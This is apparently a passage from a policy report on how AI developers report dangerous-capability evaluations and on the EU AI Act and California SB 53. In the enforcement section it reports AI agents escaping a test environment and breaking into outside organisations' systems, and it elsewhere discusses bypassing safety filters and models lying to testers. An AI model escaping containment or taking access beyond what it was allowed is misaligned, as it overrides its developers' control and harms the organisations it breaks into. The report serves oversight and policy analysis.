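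OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the *o3 and o4-mini system card*. The company also handled another test well, rewriting multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols as open-ended ones and explaining why this made them harder and more realistic. The card also reports a result suggesting that the virology test had become too easy. All the tested models beat the average human score of 40%, including GPT-4o, which was by then an old model.

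### Expert-level scores and reassuring conclusions

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argues that the companies cited test results as their reason for thinking their models were not dangerous, but that the models did well on many of the tests, and the companies rarely explained why such results were compatible with safety or what would have changed their minds. He does not argue that the models were dangerous, though he adds that poor elicitation probably made them look weaker than they were.

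OpenAI's case is the easiest to follow in detail. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which its framework rates as High. It concluded that o3 was still below that level, after the following results.

| Test | o3's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Above 20% in every category; OpenAI calls the test nearly saturated | None given |
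| Virology, one answer from a list | 59% | Average 40% |
| Open-ended laboratory protocols | All versions below 54%; one version above 42% | Expert consensus 54%, median expert 42% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | Above 63%, but no higher than 80% | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% |

Stein-Perlman writes that OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on the last three tests. This is too strong for the laboratory protocols, where every version of o3 did worse than the expert consensus and only the version with web access and no refusal training beat the median expert. But the table also supports his main point. o3 had reached the level of a good individual expert on two tests, and one version had reached the median on a third, but o3 had not reached the experts' consensus on either test with a consensus score. OpenAI did not tell readers which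 of these levels would be worrying, so they cannot work out why the model counted as on the cusp and not over it.

Google DeepMind published less information. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon, and it published scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Reed and colleagues found expert scores for those tests elsewhere. Gemini scored above the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test, which Reed and colleagues disclose in a caption. Even without that test, the results are hard to call clearly reassuring.

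Anthropic explained more of its reasoning, including its doubts. One of its tests used "creative biology" questions as a weak proxy for the thinking needed to develop a novel weapon. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, scored 41%, and the new Claude Opus 4 scored 45%, with a stated uncertainty of 8 to 10 points on each. Anthropic treated the similarity as weak evidence against a large jump in ability. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer that compares each model with the one before may never notice how much the series has improved overall. Anthropic made the same point in the card, calling it a "frog-boiling effect", and did not use the test as strong evidence of safety.

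Models also score highly on such tests when companies do not run the evaluations themselves and when the questions are not multiple-choice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work.

The dispute over hacking tests was similar, but OpenAI had a better answer to it. Many of these tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Given 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level exercises. OpenAI wrote that the model had not been able to "sufficiently succeed" in them but didn't say how much success would have been sufficient. Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI had drawn the same conclusion about another of its systems, Deep Research,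 which had reached 70%.

OpenAI's other reason was that o3 could not break into two simulated computer networks unaided, or even with a rough plan of what to do. It succeeded only when the testers supplied part of the solution as code. This test comes close to a falsification condition, because unaided success would have removed one of OpenAI's stated reasons for its conclusion. But the evidence is limited, because OpenAI made only 30 attempts in each set-up on the larger network. Zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 10% per attempt, since 0.9³⁰ is about 4%, and an attacker can try more than 30 times. An outside firm, Pattern Labs, found that o3 solved 23 of 32 easy and medium challenges but none of the four hard ones, and judged that it would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

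Stein-Perlman accepts that Google DeepMind's results on hacking tests were low enough to suggest safety, though he could not find a threshold. Anthropic reported, without giving scores, that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed.

One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as remembering what happened over a long project, so companies are right to demand very high scores before they worry. This is a serious objection to treating 59% as proof of danger, but it gives less support to the companies' conclusions. Failing a test that is easier than the real task can rule out an ability, but passing it is little evidence either way, so the developer then needs harder tests or some other reason to think the model is safe. In STREAM's sample text, a score below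 the threshold likewise counts as strong evidence against the capability, while a score above it counts as minor evidence in favour and calls for further testing.

### How attempts and tools change a score

Stein-Perlman also complains that companies elicit less of their models' capabilities than a determined user would. He admits that he cherry-picked his examples because public information does not allow a systematic comparison.

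Stein-Perlman's first example concerns part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. By his account, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two Sonnet 3.6 scores is ten times the improvement Anthropic measured from Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Different time limits or scoring rules might account for part of the gap, and Stein-Perlman accepts that there may be a good reason for it. Without an explanation from Anthropic, however, readers could not tell whether the 0.24 score reflected the model's ability or the way it was tested.

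In another of his examples, the score changed because of how the developer counted attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, and the figure became about 0.72. If a score of 0.15 meant a 15% chance of success on each independent attempt, eight attempts would be enough to get there:

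1 − (1 − 0.15)⁸ = 0.73

The real score may not behave like a simple probability, but the arithmetic shows that a jump this large can occur without any change in the model.

The largest difference involved Meta, which had tested its models on hacking tasks without giving them basic aids and concluded that they were far from dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman does not think the models were dangerous, but Meta's tests did not support its conclusion that they were safe.

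Companies also count attempts differently from test to test. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists three rules that OpenAI used. A hacking exercise counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. For self-improvement tasks, the model often got one attempt. For multiple-choice biology questions, OpenAI took the consensus of 32 answers. The institute found no mention from Google DeepMind or Meta of how they count attempts.

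The same score under one of these rules can describe very different models. If all the professional hacking exercises were equally hard for o3, it could reach 59% in 12 attempts by succeeding 7% of the time. It could also reach 59% by solving the same exercises on every attempt and never solving the others. Only in the second case could a user rely on it to solve some of the exercises on the first try.

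Whether a test should count the best of several attempts depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once whether a program has let him in, so several attempts are realistic. The same is true of much AI research, where someone can run each version of a program and keep the fastest. Anthropic used this distinction to defend reporting the average score on its creative biology test. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its best answers out of 30 attempts at each question would have scored 0.81. Anthropic argued that an attacker could not tell which answers were correct, so the average was the more faithful measure. That is a good argument for this test, and readers who reject it can use the higher number, since Anthropic published both. The argument would not justify allowing only one attempt at AI research tasks, where Stein-Perlman's criticism seems right.

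### A trial with human participants

Safety conclusions usually concern what people could do with a model, which benchmarks don't measure because they test what the model knows. Anthropic tried to measure it directly in a trial described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Of the seven companies the institute reviewed, only Anthropic reported such a trial.

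The design has several strengths: it has a comparison group, tests the model without refusals, and leaves the grading to an outside firm. But the trial is very small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, then with ten people in each of two groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the group averages is roughly ±18 points. A trial of this size could detect a very large effect but could not distinguish moderate help from none.

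Stein-Perlman calls the trial's threshold "absurd", along with the one for Anthropic's private questions on biological weapons. Two things would have to be right for such a threshold to mean anything. One is the scale. A developer might express the effect of its model as a ratio,

*r* = average score with the model / average score without it

but since nobody can score more than 100%, the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the comparison group's score. If people with only the internet average 40%, the highest possible ratio is 2.5. A developer that set its threshold at 3 would then have chosen a test that no model could fail, however good the plans were. A threshold in percentage points, like the 30 points in the STREAM example, has a similar ceiling, but a reader can see at a glance whether there is room to reach it.

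The developer also has to link the test result to harm. An attacker would still have to carry out a written plan, so the developer must explain why a given improvement in the plan leaves the risk acceptable. That explanation could draw on how often real attempts fail at the planning stage. Without it, a result above or below the threshold doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable.

Besides the trial, Anthropic had evidence from its red teamers. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that they noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. They also found that both new models made critical errors that would have stopped "many actors" from succeeding, though how reassuring this is depends on how many actors could still have succeeded.

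### What the companies could reply

Developers' strongest reply is that publishing these details could be dangerous. Details of a weapons test can help an attacker, and a full account of elicitation might help an attacker or a commercial competitor. McCaslin and colleagues accept this. They don't deduct points for leaving out sensitive material if the developer gives it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms what it saw. They also recommend publishing questions with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in 2024. But the risk of helping an attacker doesn't justify leaving out which results would have changed the developer's conclusion, since a sentence such as "we would have concluded otherwise if the model had scored above 60%" doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

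Companies can also say that experts weigh all the evidence together and that no formula could replace their judgment. For the most serious level of biological risk, Anthropic had a specialist question Claude models over two days and write a report, with no fixed threshold. He found that Opus 4 gave some help in at least one place but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. A specialist can notice things that a multiple-choice score misses, such as an error that would ruin the project. But readers of the card get only his verdict, so they can't tell how much more help from the model would have changed it. The specialist could have specified that amount before he started.

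The people judging the results may also be too close to the company to be impartial. Anthropic surveyed its own staff on whether Opus 4 could replace an entry-level researcher, and they all agreed that it could not. They knew the work better than any outsider, but they were judging a model their employer was about to release.

The third reply is that a company in doubt can add safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. Anthropic did this when it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its set of stricter protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain such weapons. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company calling this a "precautionary and provisional action". A weak argument about the model's capability then matters less, because the safety of the release no longer depends on it.

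Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model in the same card, under the less strict ASL-2 standard. Without the stricter precautions, it still needed evidence that the model lacked the dangerous ability. Anthropic said Sonnet 4 had remained below the thresholds of concern, but Stein-Perlman points out that it mostly did not explain what those thresholds meant. Anthropic also noted repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which he says does not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous abilities. The two models scored 0.37 and 0.45 on the creative biology questions, a difference within the stated uncertainty. OpenAI was in a similar position with o3. It added significant safeguards and described them in the card, but its framework did not require a formal Safeguards Report because it had placed the model below High.

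### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

Within a few months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had changed their main claim from saying that their best models could not help an attacker to saying that an attacker could not get that help. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI did so because the model might meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. By the end of August, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities.

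Assuming the worst about a model was a more honest position, given the scores. It also removed part of the problem with benchmarks, because the developer no longer had to prove that a score of 59% was harmless, although it did need separate evidence for its new claim.

The developer first has to define what the safeguards should stop. A filter that blocks requests for complete weapon recipes might still let through a long series of innocent-looking questions whose answers together provide the same information. The developer then has to show how well the safeguards hold up against people trying to get past them, including how skilled those people were, how long they had, what they knew about the filter, and how often they succeeded. In the sample text for STREAM, the imaginary developer reports 47 techniques for getting round refusals and 240 hours of work on methods of attack, which is much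 more informative than "extensive red teaming".

If a filter blocks all 1,000 independent attempts by testers, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a filter with that rate would block all 1,000 about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This estimate assumes that attackers use the same methods as the testers, but they can invent new ones. As with Heron's filter, even a small failure rate may be too high if attackers can keep trying, so the developer also needs evidence that it would notice and ban someone who does.

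A company can get a misleadingly reassuring result by hiring unskilled attackers or giving them too little time. Stein-Perlman's complaint about under-eliciting models can apply to red teams too.

The claim that no method reliably gets dangerous answers past the filter is easier for outsiders to refute than the old claim about capability, because they can use the filtered product and look for such a method. They can't easily confirm the claim, because they don't know whether the filter runs in every version of the product or on every customer's account. The developer can also change the filter the day after the card comes out, whereas a capability result describes a fixed model.

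None of this protects against someone who steals the model and runs it without the filter. The developer has to argue separately that its security would prevent theft, and specify which thieves it would stop, since a lone criminal, a foreign intelligence service and an employee with server access call for different defences. Outsiders can test almost none of these defences, and a company cannot publish them in full without weakening them, so the evidence would have to come from an independent inspector who had seen them.

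## 2024–2026: documents required by the EU AI Act

Public cards contain little evidence about a developer's security and often too little about its tests. The European Union's AI Act lets a regulator demand evidence about both. The Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the companies that develop these models. It must keep most of the information they give it confidential.

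### Who gets which document

Article 53 of the Act sets out the duties of every developer of a general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as amended in July 2026. A developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on its evaluation results, and Annex XI lists the minimum contents. The AI Office and national authorities can see this documentation on request.

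The developer must also inform companies that build on the model, such as a firm that turns it into a customer-service chatbot. *Annex XII* lists what these companies must be told, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and how it interacts with other software. The companies need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, partly because they have their own duties under the Act.

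Article 53 requires only one document to be made public, a summary of the training content that follows an AI Office template. An author might use it to find out whether her books could be in the data. It does not cover test results, so it does not help readers check safety claims.

Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare the first two sets of documents, but they must still publish the summary. They lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under Article 55, developers of any model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

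The Act separately requires technical files for high-risk systems. These rules have been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Article 53 does not settle how much detail a developer has to give, so the EU supplements it with a voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with comments from over 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

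| Document | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| Information for companies building on the model | Those companies | Without asking; answers to further questions normally within 14 days |
| Summary of training content | Anyone | Published |
| Model Report (the Code's safety report for systemic-risk models) | AI Office | By the time of release, with a possible delay of 15 business days |
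| Summary of the Model Report | Anyone | Only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks |

### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, includes a *Model Documentation Form* that covers the first two rows of the table. Three boxes beside each item show whether the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model may have the information. Often all three get an answer, but some get a more precise one than others.

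| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 50–100 billion | The same range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Computing power used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Evidence of the model's identity, such as a digital fingerprint of the file | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
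| Steps taken to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With precise figures, the AI Office can check some answers against others. A common rule of thumb for the computing power used in one pass through the training data is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. Among the form's sample values are 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. A model with both would need about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. If its developer reported 2.4 × 10²⁵, another of the sample values, the AI Office could ask what the rest was for. There might be a good answer, such as several passes through the data or a long period of further training. A national authority would know only that the model had 50–100 billion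 parameters and about 2 × 10¹³ tokens, for which the rule gives anything from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵, so it could not tell from these figures which side of the threshold the model was on.

The form is much weaker on performance because it has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53 includes them in the technical documentation. A developer could therefore complete the form without reporting any error rates, which were the main content of the 2019 model card. The AI Office can ask for additional information, but it must state a legal basis and purpose for each request and may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work at the time.

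Signatories keep each version of this documentation until ten years after the model's release. The chapter encourages them to consider publishing some or all of it but doesn't require them to.

### The Model Report, step by step

For models with systemic risk, signatories also write a Safety and Security Model Report, the Code's closest equivalent to a system card. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the requirements. Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, falls under these rules.

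Heron's developer starts by describing the model's architecture and training, the versions it plans to release and how its own staff use the model. The developer also has to provide the principles Heron should follow, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This information helps a reader judge whether a refusal in a test came from the model's training or from instructions that a customer might be able to change.

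By this point the developer must have a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that Heron has not reached. In the report, it then explains in detail why it accepts the risk and states how much safety margin it has allowed for problems such as weak elicitation or safeguards that users bypass. It must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which this justification would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision, including any influence from outside evaluators.

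The third part is the evidence. The developer reports all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explains for each test what the tasks were, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. It compares Heron's scores with human scores where those exist. It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. The report has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more.

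Five samples would probably reveal a widespread fault. Suppose a software bug cut off Heron's tools in 20% of its attempts at a hacking test, making the model look weaker than it is. The chance of seeing the bug in at least one of five samples would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the bug affected only 5% of attempts, the chance would be 23%, and the AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. Rare but alarming behaviour, such as a model lying to its testers once in a thousand attempts, would almost certainly not appear in a sample of five. The Code partly covers this case by requiring developers to include any particular transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but the developer must first find the transcript and decide that it matters.

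Signatories must also provide any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. They must have qualified independent evaluators test the model unless they searched and could not find any, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. OpenAI used a version of the second exception in 2025 when it released GPT-4.1 without a card. To use that exception under the Code, a developer must show that the new model's benchmark scores are no higher than the older model's, apart from minor differences. It must also know of no change in behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

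The developer has to revise the report if a condition listed in it comes true, if the model gains new tools or abilities, if a serious incident or near miss occurs, or if better test methods cast doubt on the old results. For its most capable models, it also sends an updated version at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late, but must immediately supply its reasons for accepting the risk. Customers could then be using Heron for three weeks before the AI Office sees any of the test results behind those reasons.

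### How this compares with public cards

Reed and colleagues found no falsification conditions and no sample questions in the three 2025 cards they scored. The Model Report must include something close to both, so it is better for checking a safety claim than the cards the public can read. Its samples must also be random, unlike the cherry-picked examples in OpenAI's GPT-4 card. Five transcripts are too few to show precisely how often a model does something, but they represent an ordinary attempt more fairly than selected examples do.

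The requirement to list conditions is useful because a signatory has to update its Model Report if somebody obtains a result that the signatory said would refute the report's conclusion. The signatory has also promised to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. If a public card named such a result and somebody obtained it, the developer could ignore it.

Much depends on how precisely developers write the conditions. Heron's developer could write either of these:

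> The justification would no longer hold if Heron's capabilities increased substantially.

> The justification would no longer hold if access to Heron raised novices' success rate by 15 percentage points or more, or if testers got past its filter on more than 5% of dangerous requests.

Both sentences name a foreseeable condition, but the AI Office could hold the developer only to the second, because under the first the developer can always deny that an increase was substantial. The Code does not specify how precise a condition must be, but its general rules require the risk tiers behind the decision to be measurable, which favors precise conditions.

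The conditions may also concern only future events. A developer could list the discovery of a new way round its filter, or the theft of the model, without explaining which results in its own tests would have changed its conclusion. The STREAM criterion on falsification calls for that explanation. The Code also doesn't require a developer to set its conditions before testing. Signatories have to finalise their safety frameworks at least two weeks before release, but they may already know the scores by then. The deadline prevents a company from moving a threshold on launch day, but not from choosing one just above the model's score.

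The other advantage over a typical card is the quality of the tests. STREAM covers only reporting, but signatories of the Code also promise tests with "high scientific and technical rigour", elicitation at least as good as a relevant attacker's, and enough time for the testers. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Signatories can show that a test is reproducible by giving the AI Office the test's data and code through a secure channel.

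### The case for keeping the reports confidential

Publishing some of the material in a Model Report would be dangerous or would seriously harm the developer's business. The report describes the measures against theft of the model and the limitations of the safeguards, which would help anyone trying to get past them. It also has to outline how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months. A company that had to publish these plans would probably describe them as vaguely as it could.

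Because the AI Office's staff must protect the information they receive, a developer also cannot refuse to describe a biological test to them on the grounds that the details are too dangerous to share. Developers may be more willing to record doubts about a result in a document that journalists and competitors won't see, though no one outside can confirm this.

After release, the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and promise not to retaliate over their findings. It can normally delay publication of those findings by no more than 30 business days. Unlike the public, these evaluators could repeat the Heron trial. This access may be the most useful part of the Code for people who will never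 see a Model Report, because the evaluators can publish what they find. However, they might not know what the developer had claimed to the AI Office.

### The case against

The Open Data Institute objected that signatories do not have to share their model documentation publicly, and asked for public reporting requirements. The public summary of a Model Report does little to address this objection. It needs to contain only "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require them to include the conditions or the samples, which would most help an outsider check the conclusion. California's law, by contrast, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model.

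Much of the useful criticism of cards, including Stein-Perlman's, has come from people with no official role, who could read the cards because they were public. A Model Report gets that scrutiny only if the AI Office has enough staff to provide it. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter said the Office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They praised the unit's existing staff but said there were too few, and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. Since then the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can draw on a panel of 60 outside experts.

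In November 2026, three civil society groups organised an open letter to EU leaders that makes a related complaint, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter as saying that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, so the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. The same problem affects the random samples, because the AI Office has only the developer's word that they are random unless it obtains the full set of transcripts or runs the test itself.

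Secrecy is hardest to justify for the conditions under which a developer's reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. Suppose Heron's developer has told the AI Office that its reasons would fail if anyone found a method that gets past the filter on more than 5% of dangerous requests. A university researcher then finds a method that works on 20%. She wouldn't know that she had refuted the official case for Heron's release, whether she published the method or told only the company. If the condition were public, she could point this out, and others could ask whether the developer had updated its report. Publishing the condition would not help an attacker. The Code would be better if it kept the security details confidential and made the conditions public.

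Outsiders also have few ways to prompt an investigation. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office has opened. Staff and contractors can report anonymously, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. Individuals can use the general complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers under Articles 53 to 55. The researcher could still write to the AI Office, but she has no formal channel for a complaint about Heron's Model Report.

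### Who has signed

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In July 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it promised to write Model Reports but must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. In March 2026 an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories. They do not have to give the AI Office a Model Report under the code, but Article 55 still applies to them if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a longer transition period, so a company may have different duties for different models.

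### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and restrict access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*; Help Net Security). It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million.

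The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests, one of which covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

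The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. So a year after the rules began to apply, many developers had still not published the one document that Article 53 requires developers to make public. Some may have had only older models that were still in the transition period, and a request does not prove that a company broke the law.

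A second round followed a series of security incidents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such a breach is also a reason to update a Model Report. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, the AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

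On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about the number of incidents, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that both companies had reported incidents. But she told journalists that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission needed public information to discover what it had not been told, which weakens the case for relying on confidential reporting alone.

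The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

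By then, the Commission had not announced whether it had found any Model Report adequate or inadequate, and it had not fined anyone under these rules. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies therefore knew whether the Commission would accept a vague condition like the first one for Heron.

The planned proceedings may not settle that question either. The incidents happened during internal testing, and the Act exempts some research before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If it does, the companies' risk assessments will be central to the case, but the first argument may be over whether the Act applies. The Commission has time to pursue it. Draft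 procedural rules described by Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* would let various investigative steps restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

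## 2025–2026: transparency reports under California law

California chose to have developers publish their reports, while the EU relies mainly on confidential ones. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. In June 2025 the group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which followed the principle "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a later report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold most of the technical expertise, while government bodies get the power to check their claims.

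Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law is fairly detailed about what companies must publish but much less detailed about how anyone would verify it.

### Who has to publish what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

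Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb from the last section, training took about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

so Heron would be presumed risky in Brussels and exempt in Sacramento. But later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the California total. Another 7 × 10²⁵ operations of further training would take Heron over the line.

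Outsiders usually can't work out whether the law covers a developer, because most large developers keep their computing power secret and the law doesn't make them publish it. A reader who finds no report for a model may not know whether the developer broke the law or wasn't covered. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

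A covered developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

| Content of the report | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Website, a way to contact the developer, release date | Yes | Yes |
| Languages and types of output | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses, and general restrictions on use | Yes | Yes |
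| Summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| How far outside evaluators were involved | No | Yes |
| Other steps taken to follow the developer's safety framework | No | Yes |

A developer with less than $500 million in revenue can therefore comply without reporting any test results. Such a report would contain less about the model's performance than Mitchell and colleagues' two-page card for the smiling classifier.

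Large developers must disclose more, but only in summary and only about catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The requirement doesn't cover error rates for older men, or most of the items that make a test result checkable, such as the elicitation, the number of runs and the score that would have changed the conclusion.

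Developers can comply by putting the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", instead of writing a separate one. This is sensible, since a separate document would mostly repeat the card. But the law therefore did not force developers to change the format of their cards, and they need not mark which passages of a 200-page card are legally required.

The clearest improvement is in timing. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after release, and xAI took six weeks with Grok 4. For a model above the threshold, either delay would now be a violation that outsiders could detect by comparing dates. The companies' old explanations would also be weaker. OpenAI could no longer rely on its own definition of a "frontier model", as it did with GPT-4.1, because California defines the term by the number of operations used in training. Google called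 its release "experimental", and the statute does exempt access given to third parties primarily to develop or evaluate a model, but it would be hard to describe a release to all free users of an app that way.

### What the law adds to a voluntary card

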